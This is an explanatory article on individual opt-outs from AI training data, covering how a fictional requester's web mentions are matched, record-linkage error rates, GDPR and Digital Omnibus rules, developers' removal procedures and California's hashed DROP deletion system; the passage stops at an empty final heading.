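# Individual opt-outs from AI training data: matching, error rates and verification

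## What it means to opt a person out of training data

A person-level opt-out is a request that an AI developer keep data about a named individual out of training, wherever that data appears. Developers train language models and image generators on very large collections of text and pictures. Much of this material comes from the public web, where automated programs called crawlers copy pages in bulk without asking the people the pages describe. Some of those people object because a page is wrong, old or intimate, or because they don't want their data used for training.

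A training dataset doesn't have one entry per person, as a mailing list does. It consists of passages, images and records, most of them the work of somebody else. Each item about a particular person is a *mention* of that person. The *requester*, the person who asks the developer to leave them out, may have a handful of mentions or many thousands, and the developer has to find them before it can remove them.

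### From a web page to a chatbot's answer

Suppose the requester is Helen Marsh, a fictional hydrologist at an English university. Four web pages mention her. Her university's staff page gives her full name, job title and photograph. A local newspaper quoted "Dr Helen Marsh, 41" after a flood. On a forum, a friend wrote that "Helen from the river lab" was off work with depression. A people-search site copied an old directory entry, "Marsh, H.", with an address she left nine years ago. Helen knows about the staff page and the news story but has never seen the other two.

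First, a crawler collects the pages. Some developers run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Many also rely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes repeated snapshots of the web. Each snapshot preserves a page as it was when crawled, so if the newspaper later deletes its story, the older snapshots still contain it.

Next, a curator turns the raw archive into a dataset. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes this step for DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its curators took Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, extracted each image's address and descriptive text, and downloaded the images. They ran filters to remove sexual and toxic content, marked the faces that a detection program found, and removed duplicates. They then released a table of image addresses and captions, with a script that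 downloads the images afresh for each user and blurs the marked faces by default. If Helen's staff photograph had gone through this process, her face would probably be blurred, but her name would still be legible in the caption. If the university then took the photograph down, later users could not download it from that address, but the caption would stay in the table. Curators of text datasets follow similar steps, but they keep the text itself.

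The developer then filters and mixes its datasets again and trains the model by gradually adjusting its numerical parameters until it predicts the data well. The trained model contains no file about Helen that anyone could delete, but it may be able to reproduce some of what the pages said. Finally, a user asks a chatbot who Helen Marsh is, and it answers.

An opt-out could act at any of these stages, with different effects:

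- At the website, the host can delete a page or tell crawlers to keep away. This affects future crawls and leaves old snapshots alone.
- In the archive or the dataset, a curator can delete a mention. This does not reach copies that others have already taken, and Hong and colleagues put downloads of the DataComp datasets at 2.2 million.
- Before a training run, the developer can filter its own copy. A person-level opt-out, strictly speaking, asks for this.
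- In the finished model, the developer can attempt *unlearning*, which means altering the model so that it behaves as if it had never used some of the data.
- At the answer, the developer can apply *output suppression*, which stops the product from showing certain information and leaves the training data as it was.

No one who handles Helen's data is obviously responsible for removing it. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same type, and wanted them taken down. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

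### Four kinds of opt-out

The best-known way to opt out is by website. A site can publish a text file, robots.txt, that lists what named crawlers may not fetch, but crawlers can ignore it. Few sites use it to opt out of AI training. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million sites from Common Crawl's lists for five European countries in October 2026. The share opting out ranged from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech ones. The true shares are probably higher, because Common Crawl's lists lack most sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on the Slovak list.

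Often the site's owner did not make the choice either. Lawenda traced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones to defaults that a shop platform or hosting company had set for its customers. Where owners had to turn on the opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% of a vendor's sites had done so. The opt-out may also cover less than it seems to. Among sites that opted out by naming particular AI crawlers, the share that also blocked Common Crawl's crawler ranged from only 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. Helen's university could block GPTBot and still allow her staff page into Common Crawl's archive, which many developers use.

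A second approach applies the opt-out to individual creative works. European copyright law lets developers mine text and images that they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has reserved that use. Helen has nothing to reserve here, because the newspaper owns its story, the friend wrote the forum post, and the photographer or the university probably owns the portrait. Hong and colleagues separate these roles because the person an item is about, its owner, its uploader and the host of the site can be four different parties. In practice, work-level reservations are mostly made in the same file as website opt-outs, since robots.txt carried more than 93% of the opt-outs that Lawenda counted in every country. Site owners often don't hold the rights to what they publish.

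Account-level opt-outs are the easiest to carry out. Users of a chatbot or a social network can flip a switch in their settings to tell the company not to train on what they type or post while logged in. Each item already carries the account's identifier, so the company can select them all with one query. Helen's switch would cover her own conversations but none of the four mentions.

Only an opt-out by person would cover all four, and only this kind requires someone to decide whom a passage is about. A site's opt-out signal applies to its domain, and a settings switch applies to an account. Opt-outs by work also require matching, because copies spread. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) calls it unachievable to opt out every instance of a copyrighted work. But a copy resembles its original, so a program can compare the two. The friend's post and the directory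 entry share hardly any words, and neither page states that they are about the same person.

Helen cannot fill the gap by sending a list of addresses, because she does not know about half of the pages. Hong and colleagues make the same criticism of the tool for searching CommonPool and requesting removals, because people have to know or suspect that they are in the dataset and then do the searching themselves. The developer therefore has to work out which records are about Helen. For the directory entry, this is *record linkage*, which means deciding whether two records refer to the same person when they share no reliable common identifier. For the news story and the forum post, it is *entity linking*, which means deciding which person a name in running text refers to. Statisticians who link government records faced this problem with opt-outs well before AI developers did. In *Quality assessment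 in data linkage*, Doidge, Christen and Harron (2021) ask how anyone can know that they have excluded the people who opted out if they are unsure which records belong to whom.

### Counting the errors

A matcher makes a *false match* when it attributes a mention of someone else to the requester, and a *missed match* when it fails to find a mention of the requester. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* (Harron, Doidge and Goldstein, 2020) traces false matches to details that different people share, as when two members of a household have the same surname, sex and postcode. Missed matches come from misspelt names, missing details and changes over time, such as a move to a new address. Helen's old directory entry is likely to be missed because her details have changed since it was published.

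Some invented counts show how the usual measures relate. Suppose the developer searches its data for "Helen Marsh" and finds 10,000 candidate mentions, of which 100 are about Helen the hydrologist. The rest are about other people called Helen Marsh, including an estate agent and a marathon runner.

| | About the requester | About someone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher accepts | 80 | 99 | 179 |
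| Matcher rejects | 20 | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of candidate mentions that refer to the requester, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. *Recall* is the share of mentions of the requester that the matcher finds, 80 out of 100, or 80%, so the missed-match rate is 20%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of mentions of other people that the matcher wrongly accepts, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of accepted matches that are correct, 80 out of 179, or about 45%.

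So a matcher that wrongly accepts only 1% of strangers' mentions still produces more wrong matches than correct ones. This happens because of the base rate: strangers' mentions outnumber Helen's by 99 to 1, so 1% of theirs is more than 80% of hers. If half of 10,000 candidates were hers, the same matcher would accept 4,000 correctly and 50 wrongly, for a precision of almost 99%.

A developer can also lower its reported false-positive rate without changing what it deletes. *An Introduction to Data Linkage* (Harron, 2016) notes that analysts can define the total number of non-matches in more than one way. If a developer counted a billion unrelated passages as correct rejections, it could divide the same 99 errors by a billion and report a rate of about one in ten million. For a similar reason, Doidge and colleagues consider recall and precision more informative than specificity, which is 1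 minus the false-positive rate.

Recall also has a weakness, because it depends on knowing every mention of the requester. A search for "Helen Marsh" doesn't find the friend's post, which gives no surname. The post is still a missed match, and probably the one Helen would mind most, but it isn't in the table.

A stricter matcher makes fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Which error is worse depends on the purpose. Doidge and colleagues say that missing someone is worse when tracing people exposed to an infection, while reaching the wrong person is worse when contacting patients about a sensitive condition. Both errors matter for an opt-out, because a missed match leaves text about Helen in the data, and a false match deletes text about an estate agent who didn't ask to opt out and may want to be known.

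The literature uses "false match rate" for two different quantities, so published error rates need careful reading. Thomas Belin's *Proposed Improvement in Computer Matching Techniques* defines it as the number of false matches divided by the number of declared matches. This is 1 minus precision, or 55% in the table. In biometrics, such as fingerprint recognition, the term means the share of impostors' samples that a system wrongly accepts, according to *False Match Rate (FMR)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST. That corresponds to the false-positive rate, which is 1% in the table. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter's classic 1969 theory of record linkage also divides false links by all non-matches, according to Haque and Mengersen's *Assessing the accuracy of individual link with varying block sizes and cut-off* (2020).

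Belin examined a US Census Bureau matching program, built on Fellegi and Sunter's method, that let its operator set a tolerable false match rate. When the rate was set to 0.1% on data from a 1986 test census in Los Angeles, 5% of the declared matches were false. Belin attributed this to the program's assumption that agreement on one detail, such as surname, is independent of agreement on another. But the two figures could differ widely even if that assumption held, because the tolerance is a share of all non-matches and the result is a share of declared matches. A developer's claim that its false match rate is below 1% therefore means little unless the developer says which of these the rate is a share of.

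### Checking the person and checking the company

"Verification" is also ambiguous. *Requester verification* means checking that the person asking is who they say they are. The developer does this before searching, because otherwise a stranger could have Helen's data removed, or Helen could have the estate agent's data removed. One drawback is that the developer may collect more personal details from someone who wanted it to hold fewer.

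*Compliance verification* means checking that the developer did what the requester asked. Helen, or a regulator or auditor acting for her, needs evidence from the company because she cannot inspect the training data herself. Companies often do not disclose it, as Hong and colleagues observe. A company can therefore require a passport from every requester without giving any of them proof of removal. The chatbot's answers about Helen are weak evidence. If it declines to answer, the reason may be output suppression, with all four mentions still in the training data. If it describes her correctly, it may have just read her staff page through a live web search.

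Whether a person-level opt-out is worth having depends on how reliably a developer can find one person's mentions among billions of passages, most of which that person has never seen. It also depends on whether a promise to remove those mentions means anything if nobody outside the company can check.

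## What the law requires and what developers offer

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a person-level opt-out in law. It covers any information about an identifiable living person, including what crawlers copy from public pages. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, so Helen Marsh has much the same rights as someone in the EU. She can object to the use of her data and ask developers to erase it. A developer can refuse on several grounds, including that it cannot tell which data is hers.

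### Objection and erasure

A company needs a legal basis before it handles personal data. Private companies that scrape the web for AI training often rely on *legitimate interest*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, described the test for this basis in a July 2026 consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The developer must have a legitimate interest, must need the personal data to pursue it, and must check that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. A developer that meets this test can train on Helen's staff page without asking for her consent.

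Helen instead has the right to object under Article 21. She must give grounds relating to her particular situation. The developer must then stop using her data unless it can demonstrate compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The same article is stricter about direct marketing, where a company must stop using someone's data as soon as they object, whatever their reasons. Helen could easily explain why she doesn't want a developer to use a forum post about her depression, but it is less clear what she would say about her staff page, other than that she would rather not be in the dataset.

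Article 17, the right to erasure, applies when an objection succeeds or when the developer had no lawful basis. It has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information, which a developer might invoke for the newspaper's flood story. The developer normally has one month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex. While the two sides argue about whose interests prevail, Article 18 lets Helen demand that the developer store her data without otherwise using it, which could keep the data out of a training run due to start the following week.

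The forum post has extra protection because it concerns Helen's health. The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, describes almost the same case. It says a developer must erase sensitive data when the person it concerns reveals that the developer holds it and no exception applies. But Helen has never seen the post, so she can't tell the developer about it.

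The GDPR generally requires companies that obtain data about people from other sources to tell those people. The EDPB accepts, however, that large-scale scraping often makes it difficult or even impossible to identify and inform everyone, and that a developer might then not have to notify people individually. Without that notice, Helen would have to guess which developers hold pages about her and write to each of them.

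### If the developer cannot tell whose data it is

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a developer that doesn't need to know whose data it holds doesn't have to collect or keep extra information just to answer requests. If it can demonstrate that it cannot identify the requester, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including erasure, no longer apply unless the requester supplies information that makes identification possible. Article 11 doesn't remove the right to object, which is in Article 21, but Article 12 lets a developer refuse any request under Articles 15 to 22, including an objection, once it has demonstrated that it cannot identify the requester.

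The CNIL announced its recommendations in *AI and GDPR* (2025) and has since revised their wording. The earlier text, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, says that a developer doesn't in principle need to identify the people in its training data, and the revision keeps this point. A curator who blurs faces, for example, doesn't have to keep the originals so that people can later find themselves. Blurring protects the people pictured from strangers, but it also makes it harder for them to withdraw their photographs.

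Developers cannot dismiss a request just because they don't know who the requester is. The CNIL says a requester can supply a picture or a username, and it recommends that developers tell people in advance what information would help identify them, especially people who share a name with others. Developers may ask for proof only if they have reasonable doubts that the data belongs to the requester, and they may use the extra information only for identification.

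In one of the CNIL's examples, which is close to Helen's situation, a developer has scraped so many web pages that searching them by keyword is very difficult. The developer could ask the requester for the addresses of the relevant pages and index its dataset by address, as Common Crawl does. The CNIL suggests this as one workable method but does not require it. It would find only the two pages that Helen already knows about.

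The GDPR sets no level of recall or precision at which a developer stops being "unable to identify" a person. A developer can always search for "Helen Marsh", but if it finds 10,000 candidates and only 100 are hers, it is unclear whether it has identified her. Two developers with the same matcher could respond differently, and both could argue that they had complied. One could say it cannot identify her because its matches are unreliable, while the other could accept the request and delete many passages about the estate agent.

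The EDPB concedes that a company with a scraped dataset may find it hard to determine exactly whose data is inside, and that it is therefore "not obvious" how the company can demonstrate compliance. It still holds the company to that duty, but does not resolve the difficulty.

### Objecting before training begins

An objection is most useful before training, while the developer can still drop a passage from the dataset. In December 2024, the EDPB adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* at the Irish regulator's request. The overview *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* describes it as the board's first position on AI addressed to all the national regulators. The opinion suggests that developers leave a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it, and offer an unconditional opt-out from the outset. For scraping, it also suggests that developers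 keep an opt-out list where people can object to collection from particular websites by giving details that identify them on those sites.

These measures would go further than Article 21, but they are not mandatory. The EDPB lists them as examples of safeguards that can help a developer pass the balancing test, and a developer may choose others. The opt-out list also works better for a person's own profiles than for what other people write about them. If Helen has a profile on a hiking forum, she can name the forum and her username, but she has no username to give for the forum where her friend wrote about her.

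The CNIL similarly encourages the development of "rejection lists" that a developer would consult before collecting data. A drawback of these lists is that the developer must keep the details of people who don't want it to have them, for as long as it continues crawling. The CNIL's *Informing data subjects* also recommends, as good practice, that when the data is particularly sensitive, developers pause between telling people that they are in a dataset and training on it.

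Removals also need to reach copies of the dataset that others hold. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that erases someone's data to notify everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL recommends logging downloads and adding a licence clause that obliges later users to carry out removals too. A curator who did both from the start could at least send notices, but it seems unlikely that one could trace past downloads of the DataComp datasets.

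The same rights may apply to a trained model if someone can extract personal data from it. The CNIL considers this generally true of large language models trained on public sources. But it lets developers weigh the expense of retraining, or the imperfection of filters on the model's answers, against the sensitivity of the data and the harm that its disclosure could do, such as a false statement that someone committed a crime. So Helen has weaker rights after training ends than before.

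The CNIL also recommends that a developer tell people whether it has treated their request as applying to the training data or to the model. "We have removed your data" can mean either, and if the developer changes only the model, the next one could learn the same facts again from the training data.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR and several other laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the package was presented as a way to lower compliance costs, saving €5 billion by 2029. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI systems.

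Article 88c also contained safeguards, including an unconditional right to object. With that right, Helen would not have needed to give reasons, and the developer could not have refused by citing compelling grounds of its own. It would not have helped her with Article 11, because a developer that can't find her data can't act on her objection.

The industry group EAIF (2026) welcomed the article as a clarification of what companies already do. It argued that doubts about the legal basis had led European companies to train models outside the EU, with no benefit to the people whose data was used. It also argued that the balancing test and the right to object would remain.

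The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its own version on 21 October 2026 and renumbered the article 88bis. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news analysis, this version lets developers rely on legitimate interest, keeps the balancing test, and applies the right to object under Article 21 to any use of personal data for AI, whatever the legal basis. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reports that some governments had lobbied for the reference to Article 21. The Council's wording is still weaker than the Commission's, because the right under Article 21 is conditional: people must give reasons for objecting, and developers can refuse if they have compelling grounds.

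The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that companies could use almost any personal data they can obtain, including data about people who were never their customers, and that the reference to Article 21 adds nothing because the article would apply anyway. The last point is right for scraped data, because developers rely on legitimate interest there, which already triggers Article 21. The Council's words "whatever the legal basis" could make a difference if a company relied on, say, a contract with its users, but Helen has no contract with anyone in this chain.

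noyb is on less certain ground when it claims that the text automatically assumes the company's interest to be overriding. KIberblick reads the same text as keeping the balancing test, which belongs to legitimate interest by definition. The dispute is really about whether regulators would still find against a developer once the law names AI training as an interest that companies may pursue. Even if they rarely did, a developer that received an objection would have to clear the separate and higher bar of compelling grounds.

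The Council's version has a special rule for sensitive data such as health information. Training data may contain it only as an incidental residue, and a company must delete it, but only once the company finds it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. The rule would therefore accept output suppression in place of removal, in the category where people have the most to lose.

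The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the whole package as simplification, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes streamlining AI training as one of its aims. The more specific reason for Article 88bis is legal certainty, since many developers already rely on legitimate interest but lawyers have disputed whether they may. But Ströbele Romero reports that Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data, and that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to singling out one technology in a law that had avoided doing so. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position, though Germany's complaints were largely about other matters, such as trade secrets and, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the lack of an impact assessment.

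Europe's data protection authorities share that last concern. In a joint opinion, they supported simplification but criticised the lack of an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*. The legal scholar Douwe Korff is more worried about other proposals under consideration. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises his view that they would further weaken the right to object, along with the rights to information and to an effective remedy.

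None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate with the Council. One of its two lead negotiators, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, says she will accept no compromises on data protection. The other, Aura Salla of the centre-right, wants real deregulation and thinks Europe cannot have leading technology companies without freer use of data. In early October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Any agreement will change EU law but not the UK's version, so Helen could end up with different rights from a colleague in Dublin.

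### What the Irish regulator has done

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is their lead regulator under the GDPR. The commission reports that it dealt with companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Much of this work is voluntary consultation before launch, when a company can still build in a way for people to object to the use of their data.

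The Data Protection Commission published its full account, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), in September. It has a separate chapter of about two pages on the right to object, compared with seven pages on the legal basis for using data. The summary lists improvements the Commission secured in lawful basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. It does not list the right to object, though the Commission has pressed for it in particular cases. LexisNexis' *Irish DPC secures GDPR safeguards for Meta's EU/EEA LLM training* (2025) records that the Commission's talks with Meta produced expanded objection rights, continued monitoring and a report due in October 2025.

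In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* of 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission addressed AI agents, programs that act for a user and may have access to the user's email and messages. According to the statement, several companies that had planned to train models on private messages read by their agents have committed not to. The regulator was particularly concerned about non-users, because someone who writes to a friend has no way of knowing that the friend's agent is reading the message.

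By excluding a whole type of source, the companies protect every person mentioned in it without having to decide who is who, which an opt-out could hardly do. The EDPB similarly recommends that scraping leave out websites that by their structure contain certain types of data. A developer that skipped people-search sites would drop Helen's old address without learning her name. Excluding a site also loses everything else on it, which matters little for address directories but rather more for forums.

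The Irish statement ends with a reminder that individuals have a right to opt out of AI training. It advises users of services that train models to read the companies' policies, but has no comparable advice for people who don't use any of those services.

### Public information in the United States

The GDPR treats a fact about Helen as personal data even if it is on a public website, but American privacy laws mostly do not. The California Consumer Privacy Act, for example, excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of "personal information". Publicly available information includes government records and anything that a company reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the public. It also includes anything the person told someone who then disclosed it, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience. The Act separately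 excludes truthful, lawfully obtained information on matters of public concern.

If Helen lived in Sacramento, her staff page and the flood story would almost certainly fall outside the Act. The directory entry probably would too, if the address came from a public record. The forum post's status would depend on whether Helen told her friend about the depression in confidence, which a crawler cannot determine from the page.

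Even if the post counted as personal information, the Act's right to deletion covers only information that a company collected *from* the consumer, which doesn't fit a page written by a friend. Virginia's law also extends deletion to data that a company obtained about someone from elsewhere, but it exempts publicly available information in terms similar to California's. A 2024 amendment in California clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it. The amendment doesn't bring public facts under the Act, because the Act's definition of personal information excludes them.

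A serious argument for the exemption is that the US Constitution protects the right to gather and repeat lawful public facts, and a law that let people delete themselves from public sources would soon conflict with that right. The argument is strongest for the flood story, because the public has an interest in who advised on the river. It is weaker for an address that Helen left nine years ago, because publishing it mainly benefits the people-search site. The exemption covers both, so in practice American non-users depend on what developers choose to offer.

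### What developers offer people who are not users

The procedures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and LinkedIn show the range of what developers offer. Anthropic describes its procedure in a help article on requests about training data, and OpenAI describes its own in *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes trying Meta's forms, and the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* sets out LinkedIn's options.

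| Company | What people can ask for | What they supply | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Objection, erasure or correction, where the law provides for it | Name and email address, plus screenshots, prompts or web addresses | To consider the request under local law |
| OpenAI | Removal of personal details from ChatGPT responses | The details, links to chats that show them, reasons and proof of identity | If it agrees, the details stop appearing in responses |
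| Meta | Objection to use for Meta AI, and a separate objection concerning third parties | Reasons, on the form that Instagram users described | Approval by email, in the cases those users reported |
| LinkedIn | Objection to training on a user's data | A switch in the account, or a form | No use of that data for training its models |

OpenAI makes the most clearly defined offer, which is output suppression. Anyone can apply, with or without an account. OpenAI weighs factors such as the person's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, and whether the person was a child at the time. It also says that it cannot independently investigate disputed facts. OpenAI places the procedure under the legal headings of erasure and objection, but it does not commit there to removing anything from its training data or keeping it out of the next model's. Helen would also need to send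 a link to a chat in which her details appear. If ChatGPT has never mentioned her depression to her, she has no such link, even though the forum post may well be in the dataset.

Anthropic says that it does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals, and that this limits its ability to find one person's data in response to a request. Article 11 of the GDPR describes almost exactly this situation. That may be a good reason not to build a file on everyone who appears on the web, but it does not settle whether Anthropic could find Helen's staff page if she sent its web address, which the GDPR allows her to supply as extra information.

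Anthropic adds that a trained model has no access to the original training data, though the company may still hold the dataset. The practical route it describes is for people to report outputs in which Claude included their personal data. It reserves the right to refuse requests, for instance when there is a public interest in the information. It doesn't say whether it searches its datasets for mentions of the requester, or whether it would apply a successful objection to future crawls.

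Google gives website owners more control over AI training than it gives the people described on their sites. A site owner can use a robots.txt setting called Google-Extended to keep pages out of training for Google's Gemini models, but a university employee can't do this for her own staff page. Google's privacy notice for the Gemini apps has offered people covered by laws such as the GDPR a way to object to the use of their data or ask for the correction of inaccurate data in Gemini's responses. Correcting a response doesn't settle whether the crawled page containing the data stays in the training set.

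Meta comes closer to a true exclusion from training, at least on paper, because its objections cover the use of information and not just its appearance in answers. Someone like Helen, whose four mentions all come from outside Meta's products, would need the objection about third parties, but Meta has not explained how it would find those mentions. Access also varies by region. Cole, who has an American account, saw the options only after using software to appear to be in London, and then got a message that the form was available only in certain regions. British and European Instagram users reported that Meta approved their objections by email, but they were objecting through their own accounts.

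In October 2026 Meta also changed its terms for business accounts so that it could use content from websites connected to them. After a backlash it delayed the change to 20 November, removed the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products. If Helen's running club connects its website to its Facebook page, the club accepts those terms for a site that lists many other people's names and race times. An objection made through one member's account would not obviously cover any of this information.

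## How a request identifies a person

A developer can act on a request only if it contains something to compare with the data. Helen Marsh's name would lead a developer to her staff page, but also to pages about the estate agent and the marathon runner who share it. If she added her employer and profession, the developer could pick out the staff page and probably the flood story. It could recognise the directory entry only if she also gave the address she left nine years ago. It could recognise the forum post only if it knew that her friends call her workplace "the river lab", and it could be more confident if it also knew that she had been off work with depression.

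Better matching therefore requires Helen to give the developer more information about herself, including her most private details if she wants it to find the most private page. Before the request, the developer had four pages about her that it had never connected. Afterwards it would have a single file of her old addresses, workplaces and illnesses, and a leak of that file would expose them all at once.

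### Proof of identity and impostors

OpenAI asks for a government-issued ID or another proof of identity with each removal request, and it may ask a representative to document their authority to act for the person.

A passport shows that the requester is called Helen Marsh, but not whether a web page describes her or someone else with that name. If one Helen Marsh is a hydrologist and another is an estate agent, both can have genuine passports, and neither passport would show which of them is the hydrologist. A developer could therefore verify the requester's identity correctly and still delete the wrong person's mentions.

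The check does help against impostors, who have exploited privacy requests before. In *GDPArrrrr* (2019), James Pavur and Casey Knerr tested the GDPR's right of access, which lets people get a copy of the data a company holds about them. With Knerr's consent, Pavur sent requests in her name to more than 150 businesses. About a quarter of those that held data about her released it without properly checking who was asking.

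An opt-out is less useful to a data thief, because the developer doesn't have to send anything back. But if the developer settles doubtful matches by showing the requester some passages and asking "Is this you?", an impostor would learn what the dataset contains about Helen, and even the real Helen would see passages about other people with her name.

A rival could also harm the estate agent with a false erasure request, posing as her to have her removed from a chatbot's training data. She might never find out, because nothing would disappear from the web.

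How strict the check should be depends on how much harm a wrong deletion would do. In comments on California's planned deletion system for data brokers, Consumer Reports (2024) argued that deleting a record by mistake does little harm, while failing to delete one on request does a lot. It wanted the state to accept a request once the person had confirmed an email address or phone number. This argument works well for marketing profiles, which few people would miss, but it is weaker for an estate agent whose clients ask chatbots for recommendations, because a wrong deletion could lose the agent business.

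Some people pay a removal service to make their requests, which gives another company a copy of their details. One such service, Optery, changed its terms to let it send customers' data to OpenAI and turned this on by default, according to 404 Media's *Privacy Service Optery Faces Backlash After Plan to Send OpenAI User Data*. A privacy forum noticed and stopped recommending the company, and Optery then made the transfers opt-in. Its founder, Lawrence Gentilello, said Optery chose OpenAI because it wanted a model that it wouldn't have to train on its customers' data. Customers who had hired Optery so that fewer companies would hold their details still had reason to object to the transfer, even if their data wasn't used for training.

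### A working system: California's DROP

California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) matches deletion requests to records held by data brokers, businesses that collect and sell information about people who didn't give it to them directly. Californians previously had to write to more than 500 brokers individually. The Delete Act of 2023 required the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, to build a single form that reaches them all. DROP opened to the public on 1 January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August.

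The requester first proves that they live in California. They enter personal information or sign in through Login.gov, a federal login service, and another state agency checks their residency. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), DROP stores only the result of the check. Someone who fails the check can't submit a request, though they can ask for a review within ten days.

Next, the requester enters the details that brokers will use to find them: names, date of birth, ZIP code (the US postcode), email addresses and phone numbers. They can also add identifiers for their phone, television and car. To submit a phone number, they must show that they control it. CalPrivacy may verify other details, such as date of birth, but its *Text of Regulations* doesn't require it to.

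Some companies objected that checking residency is not the same as checking identity, according to CalPrivacy's *FSOR Appendix B*, a record of public comments and the agency's replies. They warned that agents could file fraudulent requests without the person's knowledge, since brokers are not allowed to contact anyone to confirm a request. CalPrivacy replied that the platform does the verification, and that proven control of a phone number or similar identifier connects a request to a person well enough. It also argued that people have less at stake when a company deletes data they never gave it.

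### Standardising and hashing

DROP sends brokers the details as *hashes* rather than readable text. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, a slightly different text produces an unrelated one, and nobody can feasibly run the calculation backwards. A broker hashes its own records in the same way and looks for identical strings.

Two records can describe the same person in different formats, so both sides first standardise the details. They put names in lower case and remove spaces, punctuation and accents, which turns "Björn O'Connor-López" into "bjornoconnorlopez". They write dates as eight digits, cut ZIP codes to five characters and keep only the last ten digits of phone numbers.

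CalPrivacy's *Working with the data* gives the example of Danielle Johnson, born on 4 July 1985, who lives in ZIP code 91790. DROP handles her name, birth date and ZIP code in three steps:

1. It standardises the four details to `danielle`, `johnson`, `19850704` and `91790`.
2. It hashes each one separately. The hash of `johnson` starts with `K+TjOqPi`.
3. It joins the four hashes and hashes the result, which gives `PQOfn1RffEKmqMmNAzDKKaoZCwxWbQZkQzPWmQo9REA=`.

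Suppose a broker has misspelt her surname as "Jonson". Standardising doesn't restore the missing letter. The hash of `jonson` is unrelated to the hash of `johnson`, so the joined string and the final hash are different too. The broker finds no match, and it can't tell that the other three details agree, because it receives only the final hash.

Standardising corrects differences in format but not mistakes in content. CalPrivacy's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says that the rules will help brokers match "Hank Colson" to variants such as "HankColson" and "h@nk, Colson!". The first variant would match, but removing the symbols from the second leaves "hnkcolson", which lacks an "a" and would not match. Under the rules, brokers must also apply any further standardisation that they know would help, so a broker that noticed this problem would have to fix it.

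Requesters can recover some missed matches by entering more than one version of their details. CalPrivacy's *Getting ready for deletion request processing* (2026) gives the example of a woman who enters two first names, "Jane" and "Jane-Ann", and two ZIP codes. DROP creates a hash for each of the four combinations. Danielle could add a former ZIP code, or "Jonson" if she knew about the misspelling. She has to think of the variants herself, and each one is another detail she has to disclose, although DROP keeps only the hash.

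DROP produces six lists. One combines name, birth date and ZIP code, and another combines name and vehicle identification number. The other four each contain a single type of identifier: email addresses, phone numbers, phone advertising IDs or television IDs. A broker must use every list that corresponds to data it holds, unless some would produce exactly the same matches. The broker that misspelt Danielle's surname might therefore still find her by email.

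Hashing hides the details only from brokers that don't already have them. A broker that holds Danielle's email address can hash it and learn that she made a request. Brokers can recover even phone numbers they don't hold, because a computer can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers. Consumer Reports asked CalPrivacy to limit this leakage. Commenters also suggested private set intersection, a method that lets two parties compare lists and learn only which entries they share. In *FSOR Appendix A*, CalPrivacy rejected any method that would stop brokers from keeping the list, because they need it to screen data they acquire later. It relies instead on a rule that brokers may use the hashes only to comply with the Delete Act.

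### What happens after the comparison

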